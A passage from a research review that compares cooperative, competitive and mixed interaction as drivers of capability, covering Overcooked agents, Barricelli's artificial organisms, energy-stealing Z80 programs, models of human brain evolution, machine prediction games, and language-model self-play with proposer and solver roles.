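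The researchers then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver food in a cramped kitchen. Earlier work had used at most five hand-made kitchens. Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different solvable kitchens, and gave each training method three billion steps. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained on a single kitchen scored zero with unfamiliar partners, even when they had trained with varied or partly random partners. They had learned sequences of movements that worked in one kitchen. The agents trained across many kitchens had learned how to do the task more generally, and they also had the best average score with unfamiliar partners in the five original kitchens, even though they had never seen those kitchens and the other agents had trained on them.

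Eighty people then played with the agents in the two hardest of the original kitchens. The agents trained across kitchens scored higher with people than agents trained with a population of partners, but lower than agents trained in those two kitchens with E3T, the best existing method. Even so, people rated the agents trained across kitchens as more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable to work with than any of the alternatives. These agents also bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues think that getting out of a partner's way is a general habit that helps in most kitchens, even if it sometimes lowers the score.

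Variety still mattered after this training. Copies trained for another 100 million steps on a single kitchen cooperated better there but did worse in new kitchens.

These experiments show that cooperative self-play doesn't have to stall without a rival, as long as something else supplies new situations. Here, a program written by people supplied them by rearranging the same kinds of objects in a kitchen. The basic job never changed, and the kitchens did not become harder as the agents improved, so the agents could keep meeting unfamiliar kitchens for a very long time without having to learn anything beyond working in a kitchen. Jha and colleagues did not train agents on a competitive game with equally varied settings, so the results don't show whether cooperation or competition makes better use of variety.

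### Merging into larger units

Cooperation can also change the agents themselves. In symbiogenesis, separate organisms that benefit each other eventually become a single new organism. The biologist Lynn Margulis made the most influential case for this process, proposing that the mitochondria that power our cells descend from free-living bacteria. Biologists count this merger among the major evolutionary transitions, along with the origins of chromosomes, many-celled bodies and insect colonies. The larger unit formed in such a transition can do things its parts couldn't, and it encounters other units of its own size.

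Nils Aall Barricelli tested this idea in 1953, in some of the first experiments on artificial organisms. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, have now reimplemented the system. Its world is a row of cells, each of which is empty or contains a whole number. In every generation:

1. A number n copies itself n cells to the right, or to the left if it is negative.
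2. If the cell it reaches was already occupied by a number m, n also makes a copy m cells from its own starting point. This continues until it reaches an empty cell or tries the same cell twice.
3. If several numbers arrive in the same cell, a rule that Barricelli called a norm determines the result. The simplest norm leaves the cell empty when the numbers are different.

For example, a 4 that lands on a −3 leaves one copy four cells to the right of its starting point and another three cells to the left. A number that meets no others leaves only one copy in each generation, so it moves without multiplying. Groups of numbers soon form patterns that copy themselves as a unit. Barricelli called these patterns symbioorganisms and reported that some could repair damage and that others were parasites that reproduced only beside a host.

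Combining parts also increases the possible variety. If each part has two forms, n parts can be combined in 2ⁿ ways, so 20 parts have more than a million possible combinations.

Room for more variety did not produce open-ended growth in Barricelli's world. In his larger runs, with up to 512 cells and 5,000 generations, one simple symbioorganism took over and the whole row began to repeat itself, a result he called "organized homogeneity". He reported that the problem went away when different parts of the row followed different norms, or when separate worlds occasionally exchanged segments. In Cicala and colleagues' experiments, occasional exchange between linked niches also helped solve harder polynomials.

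Ashford and colleagues found that patterns also form and spread in a two-dimensional version, which Barricelli had discussed but apparently never built. Their work comes from a workshop and is preliminary. They counted numbers and collisions and measured how disordered the row was, but did not track individual symbioorganisms, so they can't say whether these became more complex. Most of the patterns have no task beyond copying themselves. In a separate experiment, Barricelli had symbioorganisms play a board game for the right to reproduce, and their play improved, but this added both competition and an outside task.

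Mergers may also limit further innovation. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues observe that the parts often become simpler after a major transition. Mitochondria now depend on genes in the cell nucleus, and the specialized castes of insect colonies have smaller brains. Simple parts are easier for the whole to control, even though clever ones can be useful to it. If the parts stop innovating, the merged unit loses a source of new problems and solutions. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues consider human culture a possible exception, because people can cooperate in many overlapping groups without becoming permanent parts of any of them.

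### Programs that can steal

*Tapes Together Strong* examines cooperation between programs that stay separate and can exploit one another. The experiments start with 16,384 random programs of 32 bytes each, in the same kind of Z80 machine code that Cicala and colleagues used. In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy and meets a partner. The system joins the two programs into a loop and runs both at once, and a program uses one unit of its energy for each instruction it runs. The chance that a program runs the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy, so a program with 60 units is three times as likely to run it as a partner with 20.

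The researchers added an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from the partner but loses a fifth of it on the way. The most efficient hand-written copier takes 11 instructions. If a program makes one copy of itself and can steal 16 units once, its energy changes as follows:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

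Stealing gives a program more energy whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other each end up with less energy than two that don't steal. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In most theoretical models, cooperation can't last in this game if players meet at random and have no memory. Yet stealing fell to a low level here, even when the system paired programs at random.

One reason is that a program that steals too much can't finish copying itself. Suppose it steals δ units of energy at each of 11 copying steps. The pair starts with 48 units and loses 1 + 0.2δ per step, so it runs out before the copy is complete if 11(1 + 0.2δ) > 48, or when δ is more than about 17. In a test without mutations, stealing programs did much worse when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16, as this calculation predicts.

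Waste can't be the whole explanation, though. In another set of runs, the researchers varied how much of the stolen energy the stealing program received, from 25 to 95 per cent. On average, stealing programs made up 17 to 21 per cent of the population, with no clear trend. They made up 30 per cent when each theft took 64 units, which is hard to reconcile with starvation unless those programs stole only occasionally.

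A simpler model suggests that timing also matters. Stealing takes over if reproduction depends on the programs' energy after an encounter, because the stolen energy helps immediately, while cooperation takes over if it depends on their energy before the encounter. When the timing could also evolve, cooperation won wherever mutual stealing reduced the total energy or left it unchanged.

Cooperation did not win under all conditions. In one variation, programs with more than 128 units of energy received no free energy, and the program with more energy always ran first. When each theft took a fixed 16 units, stealing spread through a large part of the population. When the energy for each instruction instead came from the program whose memory it used, a new instruction for sharing energy spread. So whether programs helped or harmed each other depended on design details with no obvious connection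 to cooperation.

Results improved when programs interacted only with their neighbours. On a grid where each program interacted with the four beside it, copying programs became more alike and more complex, as measured by the amount of repeated structure in their code. When some parts of the grid received much more energy than others, populations that mixed at random collapsed into simple copiers with little energy. Populations that interacted locally evolved efficient copiers in the energy-rich areas, and these copiers later spread to the poorer ones.

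Programs also received energy for doing sums. A program could add a fixed number to its own input (the solo sum) or add its own input to its partner's (the joint sum). If both did the solo sum, each received 120 units, and if both did the joint sum, each received 144. If they chose differently, the one that did the solo sum received 168 and the other 48. The programs mostly switched from the solo sum to the joint one, and they solved the joint sum more often when they met only neighbours.

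The agents solved fewer sums when more free energy was available. This suggests that scarcity drives problem-solving, but free energy also makes the reward for each sum less valuable. The agents may therefore have been responding to the value of the reward rather than the threat of running out of energy.

The cooperators in these experiments left their partners' energy alone, but they reproduced by overwriting other programs' code, so survival pressure remained. Capability also had little room to grow, because the experiments included only two kinds of sum, both chosen by the researchers. The experiments show that cooperation can persist under survival pressure and support some simple problem-solving, but not that it can keep producing new problems.

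### The growth of the human brain

Human evolution is the best-known case in which intelligence and cooperation grew together. Brain size has roughly tripled over the past four million years, and *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018) groups the proposed explanations into ecological, social and cultural hypotheses. Ecological hypotheses emphasize problems such as finding food, while social ones emphasize living with other people. Some social hypotheses describe an arms race in which having clever companions makes it worthwhile to become cleverer.

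González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, compared these explanations in a mathematical model of a population of females. Each one divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn more skills for obtaining energy, but it is expensive to grow and maintain. The researchers varied how often she faced four kinds of challenge and looked for the mixture that gave adult brain and body sizes closest to those of modern humans:

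| Challenge | Example | Share in the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Alone against nature | Finding food alone | 60% |
| With a partner against nature | Finding food together | 30% |
| Against another individual | Manipulating a companion | 0% |
| With a partner against another pair | Conflict between groups | 10% |

These figures are shares of the challenges that individuals faced, not measures of how much each kind of challenge contributed to the larger brain. In the model, cooperation made brains smaller, because a female who can rely on a partner's skills saves energy by learning less herself. The best fit for Neanderthals, whose brains were slightly larger than ours, was 80 per cent ecological and 20 per cent cooperative challenges.

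Competition didn't explain human brains either. More competition between individuals sometimes led to larger brains, but also to bodies smaller than ours. Arms races between groups could cycle or collapse. Against large-brained rivals, energy became so hard to win that growing a brain was no longer an advantage, and individuals did better by reproducing early.

Human-sized brains evolved in the model only if extra skill kept bringing substantial rewards. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have made this possible by letting young people learn from a growing pool of knowledge. Cooperation may therefore still have mattered, but through teaching and learning rather than adults combining their efforts.

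Later work with the model found that brains grew without direct selection for larger brains (González-Forero, 2024, *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*). They grew because the genes that enlarged them also tended to increase the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility in the model. Difficult surroundings and what appears to be cumulative culture created this link. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) concludes that neither cooperation nor competition caused the expansion in the model.

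If this is right, hard problems in the environment and a store of shared knowledge did more to enlarge the human brain than rivals did. But the conclusion depends on a single model with some strong assumptions. The model gives every individual the same chance of surviving to a given age and makes fertility depend only on follicles, which rules out direct selection for brain size regardless of the data. The researchers also estimated each challenge's share by fitting the model to adult brain and body sizes, and they know of few independent data to check those estimates against. The model reproduces many features of human growth, such as a long childhood, but Neanderthal brains reach full size much earlier in the model than in the fossil record. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the result relatively uncertain. Brain size is also only a rough guide to capability.

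Other research gives social life a larger role. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) presents a model in which culture drives the growth of both brains and social groups. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O’Hara, 2021) compared living species and found that brain size in primates was consistently associated with ecological factors, especially diet, with some evidence for an effect of social life. Such comparisons have difficulty separating cause from effect, since large groups may favour bigger brains, or bigger brains may make large groups possible.

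## Experiments that compare competitive, cooperative and mixed interaction

Researchers can't rerun the evolution of a living species without its rivals or partners, but in a simulation they can change only what earns a reward and keep the world, the learners and the mutation rate the same. Few have done so. The clearest attempt is a guessing game for very simple machines, which Moran and Pollack at Brandeis University designed in 2017.

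### A guessing game between machines

The players are finite state machines, each of which is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state has an output (0 or 1 in the examples below) and a rule that picks the next state based on the machine's input. When two machines play, each one's output becomes the other's next input. Wolfram (2026) connects machines the same way in *Games between Programs*, for a game of matching or not matching.

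In Moran and Pollack's game, a machine predicts another by producing the same symbol at the same time. Two species of machines cooperate if both earn points when their symbols match, and compete if one earns points when the symbols match and the other when they differ. The experimenters can therefore change the kind of interaction by changing only the scoring.

Suppose the first machine, the matcher, always repeats the symbol that the other machine produced last. The second, the avoider, produces the opposite of the matcher's last symbol. Both start with 0:

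| Turn | Matcher | Avoider | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | No |

On turn 5 both produce 0 again, and the pattern repeats. Each machine earns two points in four turns whether they are competing or cooperating, but if they are cooperating, they could each earn four.

Competition gives both machines a reason to change, though not necessarily to become more complex:

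1. The matcher switches to alternating between 0 and 1, whatever it receives. It now matches the avoider every time.
2. The avoider switches to repeating the matcher's last symbol. After the first turn, the two never match.
3. The matcher switches to always producing 0, so they always match.
4. The avoider goes back to producing the opposite of the matcher's last symbol, and the matcher has to start alternating again.

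None of these machines needs more than two states. In general, a machine can match any single opponent of this kind by containing a copy of it and producing the copy's output, or avoid a match by producing the opposite. To beat its latest opponent, it therefore never needs more states than that opponent has. It can need more when it faces several different opponents, because it has to identify which one it is playing. This may partly explain why varied parasites made Avida's hosts more complex and one-on-one contests did not.

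Growth can stop even sooner under cooperation. Two one-state machines that always produce 0 match on every turn, so no change can improve their score. The same is true of any common-payoff game once the players reach the maximum payoff.

Neither competition nor cooperation necessarily produces complexity, but in Moran and Pollack's simulations both did, at least to some extent. Machines can also grow by random mutation alone, since a machine can gain any number of states but can't have fewer than one. Moran and Pollack used this change without selection, called genetic drift, as their baseline. Complexity grew faster under pure competition and under pure cooperation than under drift alone. It reached significantly higher levels in ecosystems that contained both.

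A plausible explanation is that a machine with a partner and an opponent has to be predictable to its partner but not to its opponent. Always producing 0 would suit the partner, but the opponent could exploit it immediately. A more complicated pattern might escape the opponent, but the partner would then have to become more complicated to follow it. The opponent thus keeps the group from settling on a trivial routine, and a machine that changes patterns arbitrarily does worse with its partner. This explanation fits the result, but measuring complexity can't confirm it.

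In 2019 Moran and Pollack repeated the comparison in a noisy version of the game, with a new kind of machine, a new way of mutating it and a new measure of complexity. Noise is a useful test because a machine that relies on an exact copy of its opponent can lose its place after one wrong symbol. The mixture of competition and cooperation again did best. The new measure distinguished complexity from size, which matters because a machine can have a hundred states but use only two.

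*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) still cites the 2019 work as showing that a blend of cooperation and competition can lead to greater growth in complexity. That description is accurate if "complexity" is not taken to mean "ability".

### Complexity that does nothing

In later work at Brandeis, *MODES Analysis of Prediction Games*, Willkens and Pollack (2023) examined what the extra complexity was for by applying a set of measurements called the MODES toolbox to the game. The toolbox first filters a population's history, keeping only the variants that persisted, on the assumption that these are the best adapted. It then measures change, novelty, complexity and ecological variety among them. The analysis gave some support to earlier ideas about stable states that the populations reach, but Willkens and Pollack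 still found the underlying dynamics hard to interpret.

A later Brandeis thesis combined these measurements with a procedure that removes parts of a machine that don't help it. The thesis found that the machines' genetic material could be structurally complex but largely useless. It compares this material to what biologists call spandrels, features that arise as side effects rather than because selection favoured them.

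For example, a machine might begin each game with an elaborate sequence of ten symbols and then alternate between 0 and 1 for the next thousand turns. The opening uses ten states, so a measure that excludes only unused states would count them, even though removing the opening would barely change the machine's score.

The thesis also introduced a similar game, the Collision Game. Across the two games, growth in complexity appeared to depend on the game, the kind of machine and the method of selection. This seriously limits the original finding that mixed interaction produces the most complexity. If a different selection method can remove the growth, the finding applies to one family of simulations rather than to coevolution in general.

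It doesn't make the original finding false. The mixture ranked first in both the plain game and the noisy one, with different machines and different measures, so the ranking is unlikely to be an accident of one design. But the ranking might change if only useful structure counted. Suppose a mixed population evolves 40 units of complexity, of which 10 are useful, and a competitive one evolves 25, of which 15 are useful. The mixed population would be more complex but would have less of the useful structure that complexity was supposed to indicate. These numbers are invented, but a measure that counts useful and useless structure together can't rule out such a case.

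The thesis then tried to measure usefulness directly by treating the guessing game as a task at which machines could be better or worse. The task was too hard for existing coevolutionary methods. A new selection algorithm, QueMEU, did better, and some versions of it also produced strong growth in adaptive complexity, as measured by MODES. Useful complexity can therefore grow in this kind of world, but here the progress came with a better way of selecting machines rather than a better balance of cooperation and competition.

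Structure that doesn't help now may also become useful later, so pruning it could remove what a later improvement needs. Anne and colleagues provide some evidence for this from a purely competitive setting, a simulated battle in which two sides try to eliminate each other. Their program evolves strategies for one side against 100 varied opponents, storing up to 25 different behaviours for each opponent. It then chooses 100 of the resulting strategies as opponents for the other side and repeats the process. Keeping mutations that didn't affect performance preserved intermediate forms that seemed necessary for reaching the best results.

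The same experiment confirms that size, complexity and performance do not always increase together. The version that selected only for diversity had one of the two largest increases in the size of its strategies, but another version had the largest increase in complexity. The version that selected only for quality was among the worst performers. Anne and colleagues also found that new strategies appeared more steadily when each generation started from scratch instead of inheriting results from the previous round, which complicates the view that progress requires memory. They ran each version only three times, for 20 generations of 100,000 trials, and none of the versions was cooperative.

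### Language models trained on both kinds of game

Researchers can measure ability more directly in language models, because they can train a model on games and then test it on something else. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B by self-play on two competitive games, noughts and crosses and the three-card poker game that SPIRAL also used. They also trained it on a reduced version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give each other hints and share a point for every card they play correctly.

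Yuan and colleagues trained one specialist on each game and a generalist on all three. They compared these with the original model and with a SPIRAL model, which had trained only on competitive games. The tests were seven benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge, which each model took alone and as part of two existing multi-agent systems. In the debate system, called MAD, copies of the model defend different answers and criticise each other's. In the cooperative system, AutoGen, they work on an answer together. The table gives average scores in per cent:

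| Training | Alone | Debate | Cooperative system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| SPIRAL (competitive games) | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |
| Noughts and crosses | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Three-card poker | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Reduced Hanabi | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three games | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

The generalist had the highest average in both multi-agent systems. When the models worked alone, it scored lower than the SPIRAL model and the noughts-and-crosses specialist, so any benefit from mixing the two kinds of game appeared only when it worked with other agents.

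Competitive training did not make the models worse at cooperating overall, since every competitively trained model had a higher average in the cooperative system than the original model. Scores dropped only on individual benchmarks, and these drops should not be attributed to competition. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the original model scored 47.47 in the cooperative system, the SPIRAL model 45.96 and the noughts-and-crosses specialist 45.45. But the Hanabi specialist, which had trained only on cooperation, scored even lower, at 44.95, and the poker specialist improved to 48.48.

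Yuan and colleagues interpret their results as showing that competitive games improve debate and cooperative games improve collaboration. On average, both competitive specialists did better in debate than the Hanabi specialist, which fits the first claim. The second claim fits less well, because the poker specialist did exactly as well as the Hanabi specialist in the cooperative system. Poker and Hanabi both hide some cards from each player, and reasoning about what another player knows may help a collaborator whether it was learned with a partner or against an opponent.

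The games themselves give a similar picture. Yuan and colleagues tested the specialists on a larger version of each type of game, with these average results (for the competitive games, the first number is for moving first and the second for moving second):

| Specialist | Connect Four | Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game | Larger Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 30.65 / 14.85 | 58.36 / 27.65 | 29.75 |
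| Three-card poker | 27.60 / 12.70 | 63.94 / 62.10 | 29.35 |
| Reduced Hanabi | 26.75 / 5.75 | 37.36 / 55.12 | 33.93 |

Each specialist did best at the larger version of its own game. But when moving second at poker, the Hanabi specialist scored twice as high as the noughts-and-crosses specialist, even though noughts and crosses, like poker, is competitive and Hanabi is cooperative. These games also differ in ways other than the kind of interaction.

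In at least one comparison, the training method mattered more than the kind of game. On reduced Hanabi, the Hanabi specialist scored 55.55 and the noughts-and-crosses specialist 50.48, a difference of about 5 points. A noughts-and-crosses specialist trained against a fixed expert instead of a copy of itself scored only 34.93 on Hanabi, although it got better at noughts and crosses. When the researchers kept self-play but stopped crediting each move with the rewards that followed it, the Hanabi score was 34.80. The SPIRAL model also used a different training method, so its results don't isolate the effect of competitive games.

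The differences at the top of the first table are also small. AIME, one of the seven benchmarks, has only 30 questions, so one answer changes a model's AIME score by 3.33 points and its overall average by 0.48. The generalist leads the best specialists by 0.61 points in the cooperative system and 0.95 in debate, about as much as one or two AIME answers would change the average. Its leads over the original model, 3.01 and 3.51 points, are more convincing.

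Some evidence suggests that the generalist got better at working with others. When Yuan and colleagues classified its mistakes in debates on GPQA-Diamond, failures such as ignoring another agent's input had fallen by 11.5 per cent, while basic problems such as formatting errors had fallen by about 7 per cent. The specialists' written reasoning contains similar signs. In the cooperative system, the Hanabi specialist noticed that its partner had answered without using the agreed word for ending the conversation, and considered that the partner might be unsure. This resembles working out why a Hanabi player gave a particular hint. However, Yuan and colleagues compared the generalist's mistakes with those of the original model, not with those of a model trained on competition alone.

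A fair test of mixing competitive and cooperative games would also have to control for variety. The generalist trained on three games and each specialist on one, and in the GAMESMITH experiments, training on more families of games improved scores even when all of them were competitive. Yuan and colleagues could have trained one model on noughts and crosses and poker, and another on noughts and crosses and Hanabi, with the same method and the same number of games. Even then, cooperation might not explain a difference in results, because Hanabi differs from poker in more than its rewards.

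### Changing only the rewards

A cleaner design would keep one game and vary how far the players' interests coincide. Every two-player game allows this. If the players receive u₁ and u₂, let

c = (u₁ + u₂)/2 and z = (u₁ − u₂)/2.

The payoffs in a two-player game can be written as u₁ = c + z and u₂ = c − z, where c is the average of the two payoffs and z is half their difference. Both players receive c, as in a common-payoff game, while z and −z are the payoffs of a zero-sum game. An experimenter could pay the players wc + (1 − w)z and wc − (1 − w)z, and vary w from 0 for pure competition to 1 for pure cooperation. The rules, the number of partners and the variety of situations available would all stay the same.

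The stealing programs in *Tapes Together Strong* come close to this design. With the energy changes given earlier, c is 13 and z is 0 when neither program steals. When only one steals, c is 11.4 and z is 14.4, so theft mostly transfers energy from one program to the other, with a small loss to the pair. If theft wasted nothing, c would stay at 13 regardless of which programs stole, and only the competitive part of the game would remain.

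The researchers excluded that case because it removes the dilemma they wanted to study. They tested efficiencies only up to 95 per cent and counted how many programs stole, which measures behaviour rather than capability. Extending the range to 100 per cent and comparing how well the programs solved sums would compare mixed interests with pure competition. The experiment would still have one flaw. Wasteful theft destroys energy, so changing the efficiency changes how scarce energy is as well as how far the programs' interests conflict.

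The length of the runs is harder to fix. Suppose one population gains 2 units of ability every thousand generations until it stops at 20, while another gains 1 unit per thousand indefinitely. The first leads by 10 to 5 after 5,000 generations but trails by 20 to 30 after 30,000, so a short comparison would favor the population that eventually stalls. This risk is real because Simione and Nolfi's predators kept improving for tens of thousands of generations before they stalled.

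Training the language models longer on the same fixed games would soon reach the games' limits, since the maximum score in reduced Hanabi is four points.

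## Training language models on problems that models set

A language model can get past the limits of a fixed set of games or exercises if something, such as another copy of the model, keeps writing new ones. A proposer sets problems in mathematics or programming, and a solver attempts them. Unlike the players in a self-play game, the two have different jobs, so researchers have to decide what counts as success for the proposer. They can reward it for defeating the solver, for choosing problems of a suitable difficulty, or for helping the solver improve. This choice makes the method well suited to studying the effect of rivalry.

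### How the loop works

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model in both roles on small Python programs. For the simplest type of problem, one round goes as follows:

1. The model sees a few problems from earlier rounds and writes a different one, which consists of a program and an input.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program. If the run fails, the system rejects the problem. Otherwise, the output becomes the correct answer.
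3. The model, now acting as the solver, sees the program and the input and predicts the output. It makes several attempts.
4. The system compares the predictions with the correct answer and calculates the solve rate s, the fraction of attempts that succeed.
5. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns one that depends on s.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make rewarded problems and answers more likely.

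For example, the proposer might write a program that reverses a list and doubles every number in it, and give it the input 1, 2, 3. The interpreter returns 6, 4, 2, and the solver has to work out that output without running the program. In the other two types of problem, the solver has to find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from its inputs and outputs.

As in other self-play, there is no survival pressure. How much competitive pressure the loop contains depends on step 5.

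### Rewards for the proposer

The simplest reward for the proposer is 1 − s, the fraction of the solver's attempts that fail. This makes the two roles opponents, because the proposer loses whatever the solver gains. It also gives the highest reward to impossible problems, which teach the solver nothing.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, dealt with this difficulty in simulated mazes. If a program places the walls and earns a reward when the learner fails, it can simply wall off the goal. Placing walls at random has the opposite fault, since it rarely produces anything like a maze. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second learner that is allied with the maze builder, and rewards the builder for regret:

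regret = U(second learner) − U(first learner),

where U is the reward a learner earns in the maze. Both learners score zero in an impossible maze, so the builder gains nothing from it. It gains only from mazes that its ally can solve and the first learner can't, and as the first learner catches up, it has to build harder ones. Learners trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than learners trained on random or purely adversarial ones. Regret does depend on the ally being ahead, though. A maze that neither learner can solve yet earns nothing, even if it would be a good next lesson.

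Later systems mostly use the solve rate directly. The table shows what different rewards would give a proposer for problems of four difficulties:

| Reward | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver failure: 1 − s | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Absolute Zero: 1 − s, but 0 if all attempts fail or all succeed | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| R-Zero: highest at one half (if the most common answer is the correct one) | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
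| Regret, with an ally that solves 90 per cent of possible problems | 0.9 if possible, 0 if not | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Measured improvement | Not determined by s | Not determined by s | Not determined by s | Not determined by s |

Absolute Zero's reward looks almost the same as solver failure, but it behaves differently because the system estimates s from only a few attempts. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability q. The proposer's average reward is then (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸, where the second term removes the cases in which every attempt fails. The average is 0.47 when q is 0.1, peaks at 0.65 when q is about 0.26, and falls to 0.50 when q is 0.5. With 64 attempts, the peak would move to a q of about 0.06, so the number of attempts partly determines how hard the problems become.

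*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no existing problems or answers. Its proposer and solver start as copies of one model and train separately, and the solver's most common answer to a question is treated as correct. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives the proposer's reward as 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of attempts that produce the most common answer. This share can be very different from the solve rate. If half of the solver's answers are the same wrong number and the rest are scattered, the solve rate may be zero, but p is one half and the proposer gets the full reward. If the solver makes the same mistake every time, p is 1, as it is when the solver is always right.

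### Early gains and early plateaus

Absolute Zero worked well at first. Zhao and colleagues report that it raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for a general model with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 points for a version specialised in code, although all the training problems were about Python. Code models trained on problems chosen by experts gained only 0.65 points in mathematics. Larger models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

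R-Zero raised the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. Its experiments ran for three rounds of alternating training. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* extended a close variant to five rounds and found that the loop was becoming less useful. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 30.1 to 38.3 per cent on average over six mathematics benchmarks, but the 8-billion-parameter model only from 38.9 to 39.4.

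Nearly all of the damage happened between the first and second rounds, when the proposer settled on a narrow set of question templates. Common measures of repeated wording didn't detect this because the questions were still worded differently. R-Zero already penalised near-duplicates within a batch, but that evidently wasn't enough to prevent the narrowing. The share of the proposer's answers that were correct also fell, from between 56 and 81 per cent in the first round to between 32 and 39 per cent in the last.

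The paper's explanation is that questions written in ordinary language lack the constraints of a game. The rules of chess ensure that any difficult position is a legal one, so a player can only trouble a good opponent by playing well. But a question can make the solver's answers disagree just because it is badly worded.

Vocabulary dropout makes it harder for the proposer to reuse the same templates. For each batch, the system sets the probability of a random 15 or 25 per cent of the model's tokens (words and word fragments) to zero. The proposer can work around any one set of blocked tokens, but it can't settle on one sequence of tokens because the blocked set changes with each batch.

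At 8 billion parameters, blocking 25 per cent raised the final average from 39.4 to 43.8. At 4 billion, blocking 15 per cent raised the average slightly, to 39.3, and blocking 25 per cent reduced it to 36.5. To test whether the questions themselves were better, the researchers took the last round's questions from the larger models, kept those whose answers an outside model confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on them. It scored 41.3 with the dropout run's questions and 38.2 with the ordinary run's.

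Dropout is only a partial fix, because it increased variety but did not stop the decline in correct answers. When an 8-billion-parameter proposer worked with a 4-billion-parameter solver, dropout lowered the average by 1.4 points. Even without dropout, the stronger proposer helped barely more than one of the solver's size.

### A guide for the proposer

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for a training loop that would keep working over much longer runs. They used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They took 5,000 math problems automatically translated into Lean and removed those that another model judged impossible because of translation errors. This left 3,323 target theorems.

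Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, a guide. The proposer, solver and guide all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that had already trained heavily on Lean. In each round:

1. The proposer sees each target theorem that the solver has never proved, and writes a related but simpler one.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
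3. The guide scores each new theorem for its relevance to the target and for how cleanly it is stated.
4. The solver learns from its correct proofs of theorems that it solved in at most half of its attempts.
5. The proposer learns from the reward R = R_solve × R_guide.

R_guide is the guide's score. R_solve is 1 − s, but it is zero if every attempt fails or if s is among the highest 30 per cent in the batch. Suppose the guide scores theorems from 0 to 1. A convoluted theorem that the solver proves in one of eight attempts might get a guide score of 0.2, which gives a reward of 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.175. A clean, relevant theorem that it proves in four of eight might score 0.9. If that theorem isn't among the easiest 30 per cent in the batch, its reward is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is higher even though the solver proves it more often.

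Bailey and colleagues compared several versions by fitting a curve to the share of targets solved at least once:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ).

Here C is the number of outputs the model has generated, R₀ is the initial share, C_mid sets the curve's position, B sets its steepness, and A is the level it approaches as C grows.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | Estimated limit of 67.1% |
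| No guide | Estimated limit of 65.5% |
| Proposer never trained | Worse than without the guide, better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Proposer sees no targets and has no guide | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

Without the guide, the proposer wrote more theorems that the solver could learn from, but they were less useful. More than 80 per cent of them eventually had conclusions made of several statements joined by "or", compared with under 10 per cent of the targets, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. One target was a theorem about the sides of a triangle. After 195 rounds, the full method produced a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, a case that a proof of the target could use. Without the guide, the method produced a convoluted set of alternatives.

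The guide's measured contribution is modest. The estimated limits differ by 1.6 points, which isn't much more than the 1.1 points by which an estimate could vary when the researchers dropped half of the data. Showing the proposer the unsolved targets seems to have mattered more. A proposer that never trained helped for a while, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote, so having a proposer that changed also helped.

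In fewer than 80 rounds, the full method passed the estimated limit of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets. Its own estimated limit was 7 per cent higher. It also solved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 targets that the reinforcement-learning run never solved, though it generated about twice as many outputs. After 200 rounds, it had solved more targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model with 671 billion parameters, did with four attempts at each.

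That last comparison shows how far training can take a small model on a particular set of problems, but not that the small model became the better mathematician. By then it had made up to 1,600 attempts at each target, and its total includes every theorem it proved at any point in training. The result also isn't evidence of unlimited growth, because the fitted curve has a built-in ceiling and the estimate leaves about a third of the targets unsolved. Some of those may be unprovable because of translation errors the filter missed.

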